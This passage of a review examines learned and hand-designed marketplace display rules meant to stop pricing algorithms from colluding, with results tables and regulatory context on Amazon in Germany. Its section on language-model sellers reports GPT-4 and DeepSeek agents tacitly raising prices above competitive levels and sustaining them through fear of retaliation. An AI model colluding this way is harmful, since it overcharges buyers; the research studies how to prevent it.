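which rises when prices fall or the platform shows more sellers, and contains no quality terms. Training succeeded with this reward as well. The test was an easy one, however. When both products have the same quality, as they do here, the substitute puts all the outcomes of a round in the same order as true consumer surplus. The two rewards could disagree if one product were better than the other, since hiding the better one would then cost buyers more. The substitute also still requires the platform to know μ.

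### When costs change

Brero and colleagues tested the trained rules on sellers with higher costs of 1.38, between the second and third prices on the list, and 1.67, between the third and fourth. The fixed ceiling produced zero consumer surplus in both cases because no seller could cover its cost at a price of 1.2375.

No other fixed ceiling solves the problem. A ceiling of 1.525 would keep the market open when cost is 1.38, but not when cost is 1.67. It would also limit surplus to 0.67 when cost is 1. A ceiling of 1.8125 would keep the market open at all three costs, but a cartel with a cost of 1 would choose that price anyway, so the ceiling would offer almost no protection.

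To remedy this, the group added random prices to the reward phase. In each reward round, with 40% probability, the sellers posted prices drawn at random from the list instead of using what they had learned. The platform now also earned rewards for serving buyers well at prices its rule would normally prevent, which gave it an incentive to hide fewer sellers.

The change made no difference for the fixed ceiling because the platform still does best with the strict ceiling of 1.2375. Based on the averages above, that ceiling earns 0.94 in 60% of the reward rounds and 0.62 in the rest, or 0.81 overall, while any looser ceiling earns at most 0.72. The strict ceiling still gives zero surplus at higher costs.

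A price-dependent ceiling lets the platform stay strict when one seller charges 1.2375 and the other charges more, and relax when both prices are high. The strictness removes the reward for being the first to raise prices. Brero and colleagues found that training with random prices made these rules much more open. At higher costs the platform kept showing sellers, and at the original cost it still substantially reduced collusion.

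This flexibility makes the rule less effective at keeping prices low. If the platform shows both sellers at 1.525 to accommodate sellers with high costs, sellers with a cost of 1 can earn 0.24 each at that price instead of 0.12 at 1.2375. Random prices are also only a substitute for changing costs. The platform's training never included sellers with a different cost, so it gave no information about how such sellers would adapt to the rule.

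In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platform*, a version presented at a workshop in May 2022, Brero, Lepore and colleagues report that the more open rule beat the simpler Dynamic PDP at the original cost but did worse at both of the new ones. They suggest that hand-designed rules are more effective in a market that changes a lot, unless the platform keeps learning. This is to be expected, since Dynamic PDP compares the sellers' prices with each other and doesn't need an estimate of a reasonable price, so it can't shut the market when costs rise.

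In the abstract of the NeurIPS paper, Brero and colleagues nevertheless describe the learned rules as robust and as keeping consumer welfare high when sellers' costs differ from those in training. That description is fair compared with a fixed ceiling, which leaves buyers with nothing, but too generous compared with Dynamic PDP. They are more careful in the conclusion, where they claim an advantage over the hand-designed rules only when costs are as expected. As a next step, they propose varying costs between training episodes and letting the platform remember past prices, since these may reveal the sellers' costs.

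### Sellers that had not finished learning

The sellers' unequal experience also weakens the comparison. The learned rules' scores come from training episodes, in which the sellers' exploration rate averaged nearly 80% over the response phase and was still about 60% when Brero and colleagues switched exploration off. For the hand-designed rules, PDP and Dynamic PDP, they waited until neither seller's preferred price in any situation had changed for 100,000 rounds, and averaged consumer surplus over those rounds. These rules therefore faced sellers with at least twice as much experience, and probably much more.

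This could make the learned rules look more effective than they are, because collusion takes time to learn. A seller has to discover that a price cut brings retaliation and that restraint is profitable, and it can learn these only if its rival reacts predictably. Even at the end of the response phase, there were only about 15% of rounds in which both sellers followed their tables. A random price would almost always have interrupted a punishment lasting several rounds.

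This matters little for the fixed ceiling. Random behaviour by the rival changes how much a seller earns at 1.2375 but not which price is best, so sellers would choose the same price with more learning. The ceiling would also keep its lead over the hand-designed rules, because its 0.94 exceeds the 0.77 that any one-seller rule could reach with fully trained sellers.

Under a price-dependent ceiling, a seller's best price can depend on what its rival does. One such rule sets the ceiling at the lower of the two posted prices. Against a rival that picks prices at random, a seller earns the most in a single round by charging 1.525. Against a rival that has settled on 1.2375, it does best by also charging 1.2375, because the platform would hide it at any higher price. If both have settled on 1.525, neither gains by undercutting. The prices the sellers settle on therefore depend on how they learn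 after their random pricing fades, a period the training episodes left out.

The rules trained with random prices are the most vulnerable to collusion, because they display sellers at more of the high price pairs that two patient colluders could learn to use. A fairer test would freeze each finished rule and run new sellers against it until they converged, as the group did for PDP and Dynamic PDP. Without that test, the near-maximum score of the price-dependent ceiling is evidence about sellers early in their learning, and only the fixed ceiling's result clearly extends to sellers that have finished learning.

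## Hidden costs, other kinds of seller and real marketplaces

In 2026, Gerstgrasser and colleagues, including all four people who wrote the 2022 paper, reran the platform experiment with two important changes. The platform had to cope with costs it couldn't see, and the sellers finished learning before the platform's rule was scored.

### One rule for two costs

A unit now costs the sellers either 1.0 or 1.5, with equal probability. Both sellers have the same cost and know what it is, while the platform sees only their prices. The sellers choose from 15 evenly spaced prices between 1.00 and 2.10, inclusive, and the demand formulas are unchanged.

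For each rule it tries, the platform observes two markets, one at each cost. The sellers in each market learn from scratch until their preferred prices have been stable for 100,000 rounds. The platform's reward is consumer surplus over the price cycle that follows, averaged over the two costs. Brero and colleagues had applied the same stability test to PDP and Dynamic PDP but not to their learned rules. The platform tries 10,000 rules in each training run, using an actor-critic algorithm called PPO instead of A2C. The group completed 25 runs and tested each run's final rule on 25 new pairs of sellers at each cost.

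The demand formulas imply that if the sellers competed with no display rule, surplus would be about 0.72 at the low cost and 0.35 at the high cost, or 0.53 on average. A platform that knew the cost could raise surplus to 1.10 and 0.64, or 0.87 on average, by setting its ceiling at the lowest profitable price.

| Display rule | Surplus at cost 1.0 | Surplus at cost 1.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
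| Learned rules, median of 25 runs | 0.8429 | 0.6431 | 0.7430 |
| Clipped-minimum rule | 0.8280 | 0.6431 | 0.7356 |
| Learned rules, mean of 25 runs | 0.8047 | 0.5897 | 0.6972 |
| Fixed cap of 1.55 | 0.6431 | 0.6431 | 0.6431 |
| Best rule from random search | 0.5144 | 0.4129 | 0.4636 |

The fixed cap is 1.55 because that is the lowest price on the list above the high cost. A cap of 1.08 would give 1.10 at the low cost but close the market at the high cost, for an average of 0.55.

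On average, the learned rules beat the cap by 8.4%, the comparison given in the paper's abstract. They fell 0.0384 short of the clipped-minimum rule, which has only two numbers to tune. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.025 after adjusting for multiple comparisons), although the group chose its statistical tests after seeing the results.

### The clipped-minimum rule

This rule uses the lower of the two posted prices as its ceiling, but never lets the ceiling go below 1.31 or above 1.55:

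τ(p) = min{1.55, max{1.31, min(p₁, p₂)}}

There are three cases:

- If both prices are at or below 1.31, the platform shows both sellers.
- If at least one price is at or below 1.55 and at least one is above 1.31, it shows only the cheaper seller, or both if they tie.
- If both prices are above 1.55, it shows neither.

Suppose two low-cost sellers both charge 1.55. Each earns 0.25 per round under the demand formulas. The first to drop to 1.47 has the buyers to itself and earns 0.42. Undercutting raises profit again at 1.47 and at 1.39, but not at 1.31, because below that price the platform shows both sellers anyway. A cut to 1.24 would lower a seller's profit from 0.152 to 0.133, and raising its price would get it hidden. For high-cost sellers, 1.55 is the only price that both covers their cost and gets them displayed.

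Sellers can still collude under the rule. Two low-cost sellers that both stayed at 1.55 would earn 0.25 each instead of 0.15. The platform can't stop them by hiding sellers at those prices, because high-cost sellers need to charge the same. In 25 trials with low-cost sellers, the sellers ended up at 1.31 in 20 trials, at 1.47 in two and at 1.55 in three.

Collusion probably also explains why the floor is as high as 1.31. If sellers looked only one round ahead, they would undercut each other down to the floor, and lowering it to 1.16 would raise low-cost surplus from 0.87 to 1.02. But when Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested all 120 combinations of floor and cap on Q-learners, a floor of 1.31 with a cap of 1.55 did best. Presumably the sellers stop undercutting when competition would leave them very little profit.

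### What training added

Six of the 25 runs produced a learned rule with the best score, 0.7550. The group examined one of these rules closely. Under it, low-cost sellers settled at 1.31 in all 25 trials, and high-cost sellers always settled at 1.55. It outscores the clipped rule only because the clipped rule failed to bring prices down to 1.31 in five low-cost trials.

The two rules treat every pair of equal prices identically but differ at 70 of the 210 unequal pairs, counting each order separately. Low-cost sellers that both charged 1.55 would therefore still be displayed and earn 0.25 each. Training changed the profit that sellers earn at the unequal prices they pass through while experimenting, and this was enough to lead these Q-learners to 1.31. A different algorithm might explore differently and still reach 1.55. Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave open whether the advantage would hold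 for other learning methods.

Training was also unreliable. Twenty runs scored between 0.646 and 0.755, all above the fixed cap, but the other five scored only 0.54 to 0.58, little better than competition without a display rule. This unreliability shows at the high cost, where the learned rules' mean score is below the fixed cap's.

The comparison of averages is unfair to the learned rules in one respect. The group picked the cap and the clipped rule as the best of many candidates, whereas the learned rules' average includes every failed run. A marketplace could likewise train 25 rules and keep the one that tested best, which here would have beaten the clipped rule by 0.0194. But this would take much more computing. Each training run has sellers learn 20,000 times, while trying all 120 clipped rules on five pairs of sellers at each cost has them learn 1,200 times.

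Random search had the same budget as one training run, but it is a weak baseline. Symmetric ceilings allow about 7 × 10⁵¹ rules in this market. The search tried 10,000 of them, each on one pair of sellers per cost, so luck may have had a lot to do with which rule scored best. It is unsurprising that blind guessing did poorly under these conditions.

The paper reports no scores for PDP or Dynamic PDP, which would be a more useful comparison. PDP with ties on display is the clipped rule with a floor of 1.00 and a cap of 2.10, so it was among the 120 candidates and lost. Dynamic PDP was not a candidate, because it depends on which seller held the slot earlier. In the 2022 workshop results, it did better than the learned rules at unfamiliar costs.

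The group has not tested the 2026 rules on unfamiliar costs either, since it used the same two costs that the platform trained on. If cost rose to 1.60, the clipped rule would hide every seller that charged enough to make a profit.

### Sellers that are not Q-learners

Most online sellers that automate their prices use something simpler than Q-learning. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) describes if-then repricing tools as vastly more common in online retail than reinforcement learning. Such a tool might hold the price while the seller has the buy box and otherwise undercut the seller's rival by a set amount.

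Participants built rules of this kind on a dashboard modelled on commercial ones. Each person's rule then played against another's for 50 periods, with the two sellers taking turns to change their prices. The cheaper seller made every sale, so in effect the market already had PDP. In theory, sellers can still sustain any price on the list, because each commits to a complete rule in advance and the other's best reply may be to cooperate with it.

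The experiment varied whether the dashboard offered warnings about price wars, ready-made strategies or advice from a chatbot. Most variations raised prices, mainly because people chose higher starting prices and less aggressive rules. Prices were highest when the dashboard supplied a tit-for-tat rule.

A display rule trained on Q-learners might work faster on some of these tools and fail on others. A tool that undercuts whenever it loses the buy box would soon drop its price below a price ceiling. Two tools that match each other's price could stay above the ceiling, selling nothing, until one of their owners stepped in.

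The best-known field evidence comes from petrol stations, which have no buy box. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) cites Assad and colleagues (2024), who found higher margins in German markets with two stations when both had adopted pricing software. This finding makes it harder to dismiss the concern as a product of simulation. But one can't tell from higher margins whether the software learned to punish price cuts, so the finding offers little guidance on which display rule would help.

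Language models could also act as sellers, and they avoid the main practical objection to Q-learning, which is that it is slow. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices in the two-seller market described at the start, with no prior training in that market. The model was given the last 100 rounds, its own notes and instructions to maximise long-run profit. Prices rose above the competitive level within 300 rounds, and changing the wording of the prompt affected how far they rose. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reports that the main findings also held when different kinds of pricing agent competed. This weakens the objection that collusion requires firms to adopt the same software.

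To find out why prices stayed high, the three economists rewound finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with text expressing worry about a price war. The agent then charged more. The threat of retaliation can apparently keep prices up here too, although these sellers can reason about a price war without first learning from one.

Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model, and tried three ways to bring prices down. The first was a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market. The second deducted expected damages from a seller's profit, and the damages grew with the size and persistence of its overcharging. The sellers saw the reduced profit but did not know the formula. The third added another seller that picked random prices around the old competitive level. Prompt A told the model not to undermine profitability, while prompt B encouraged risky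 experiments and mentioned that lower prices sell more. Each combination of prompt and treatment was run seven times, and the prices below are averages over the last 50 of 300 rounds.

| Treatment | Price, prompt A | Price, prompt B | Competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| Damages | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.38 |

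Damages brought prices under prompt A close to the competitive level, and the warning lowered them by about two-thirds as much. The third seller had the largest effect, but part of that is ordinary competition from another product. The ranking is tentative because there were seven runs per cell. The problem was also milder to begin with than with GPT-4.

Garra didn't test a display rule. The damages result is mildly encouraging for one, because hiding an expensive seller also works through the profit that the seller observes. But these agents read a market history and write plans, so they might work out the price ceiling within a few rounds, or realize that both can profit by staying at the top of the permitted range. Newer models may be better at realizing this. When Hillenbrand and colleagues let language models design the repricing rules, reasoning models set substantially higher prices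 than people did, often by choosing tit-for-tat. Models without reasoning mostly undercut each other, which led to low prices.

### Who could impose a rule, and who would want to

Sivachandran and Paleja object that display rules need a central platform with the authority to change payoffs or rules. Their alternative, CURB, changes how the sellers learn. It subtracts a penalty from a seller's reward when its prices depend on whether its rival has just undercut it, and it trains the seller on invented experiences in which a price cut goes unpunished. Among Q-learners in the usual two-seller market, CURB reduced the profit gain, measured from competitive profit (0%) to monopoly profit (100%), from 88% to less than 1%.

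The objection applies to petrol stations and rented flats, where nobody controls which offers customers see, but not to online marketplaces, which choose what to display on every page. CURB would also need someone with the authority to make competing firms install software that lowers their profits.

The same paper trained sellers under each rule and then tested them in a market without it, to see whether the competitive behaviour would last. The profit gain in that test was 7% after PDP and 4% after Dynamic PDP, so these figures don't measure how well the rules work while they are in force.

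A marketplace can use a display rule, but it may not want to maximise consumer surplus. Johnson and colleagues showed that whether it does depends on how it charges sellers, and Hillenbrand and colleagues note that a monopoly platform that earns its income from commission has a direct incentive to keep prices up. In the 2026 market, the demand formulas imply that revenue per visitor is highest when both sellers charge about 1.73, whatever their costs. The best learned rule yields average revenue of 1.35, against 1.43 for the fixed cap. A platform paid a percentage of revenue would therefore prefer the fixed cap, even though it gives buyers a surplus of 0.64 instead of 0.755, unless the better deals under the learned rule attracted enough extra visitors.

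Marketplaces also sell prominent positions. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, Zhao and Berman (2025) studied sellers that set a price and bid for a sponsored listing. A rule that gave the top position to the cheapest offer would reduce the marketplace's advertising income.

Zhao and Berman's results also complicate the case for intervening at all. When buyers had high search costs, Q-learning sellers coordinated on low advertising bids, which reduced the sellers' costs and brought prices below the competitive level. Amazon data covering more than 2,000 search terms fit this pattern, in that prices were lower where high search costs coincided with heavy use of pricing algorithms. The evidence is indirect, since Zhao and Berman had to estimate search costs and algorithm use from rankings, sales and price movements. Still, a platform that trained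 its display rule on sellers that only set prices could be correcting for inflated prices that its real sellers, which also bid for advertising, don't charge.

### Amazon's price controls in Germany

Amazon already does something similar to a threshold rule. It removes or declines to feature offers on its German marketplace when it considers their prices too high, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Told to Drop Price Policy, Pay $70 Million in Germany* (2026). Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt (2025), objected to these price caps in a preliminary assessment in June 2025. On 5 February 2026 it prohibited them and ordered Amazon to give up about €59 million, the amount the authority estimated Amazon had gained from the practice so far. Retail Systems' *German regulator bans Amazon price controls and orders €59m repayment* reports that Amazon may still intervene in narrowly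 defined cases, such as excessive pricing.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice will hear the case on 26 January 2027 (Schebitz, 2026, *BGH verhandelt über Preiskontrollen bei Amazon*). In Japan, Amazon has loosened its price rule for sellers after an examination by the country's competition authority (Seyfferth, 2026, *Amazon Japan lockert die Preisregel für Verkäufer*).

The simulated platform differs from Amazon in ways that matter to a regulator. It sells no products of its own, and its only goal is consumer surplus. Amazon competes with the sellers whose prices it limits, a conflict that Wolters Kluwer's *A Bee in the Bundeskartellamt's Bonnet* points out. Schebitz writes that sellers generally can't tell how Amazon calculates its thresholds. A learned rule would be just as opaque if the marketplace kept it secret, but in a market as small as the simulated one, the marketplace could publish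 the rule as a table of 120 price pairs.

Even a published, well-intended rule could conflict with the German decision. An exception for excessive prices might cover a ceiling that only stops sellers from charging cartel prices. It seems much less likely to cover the best rules of 2026, which push low-cost sellers' prices down to 1.31, when ordinary competition would have left them at 1.47.
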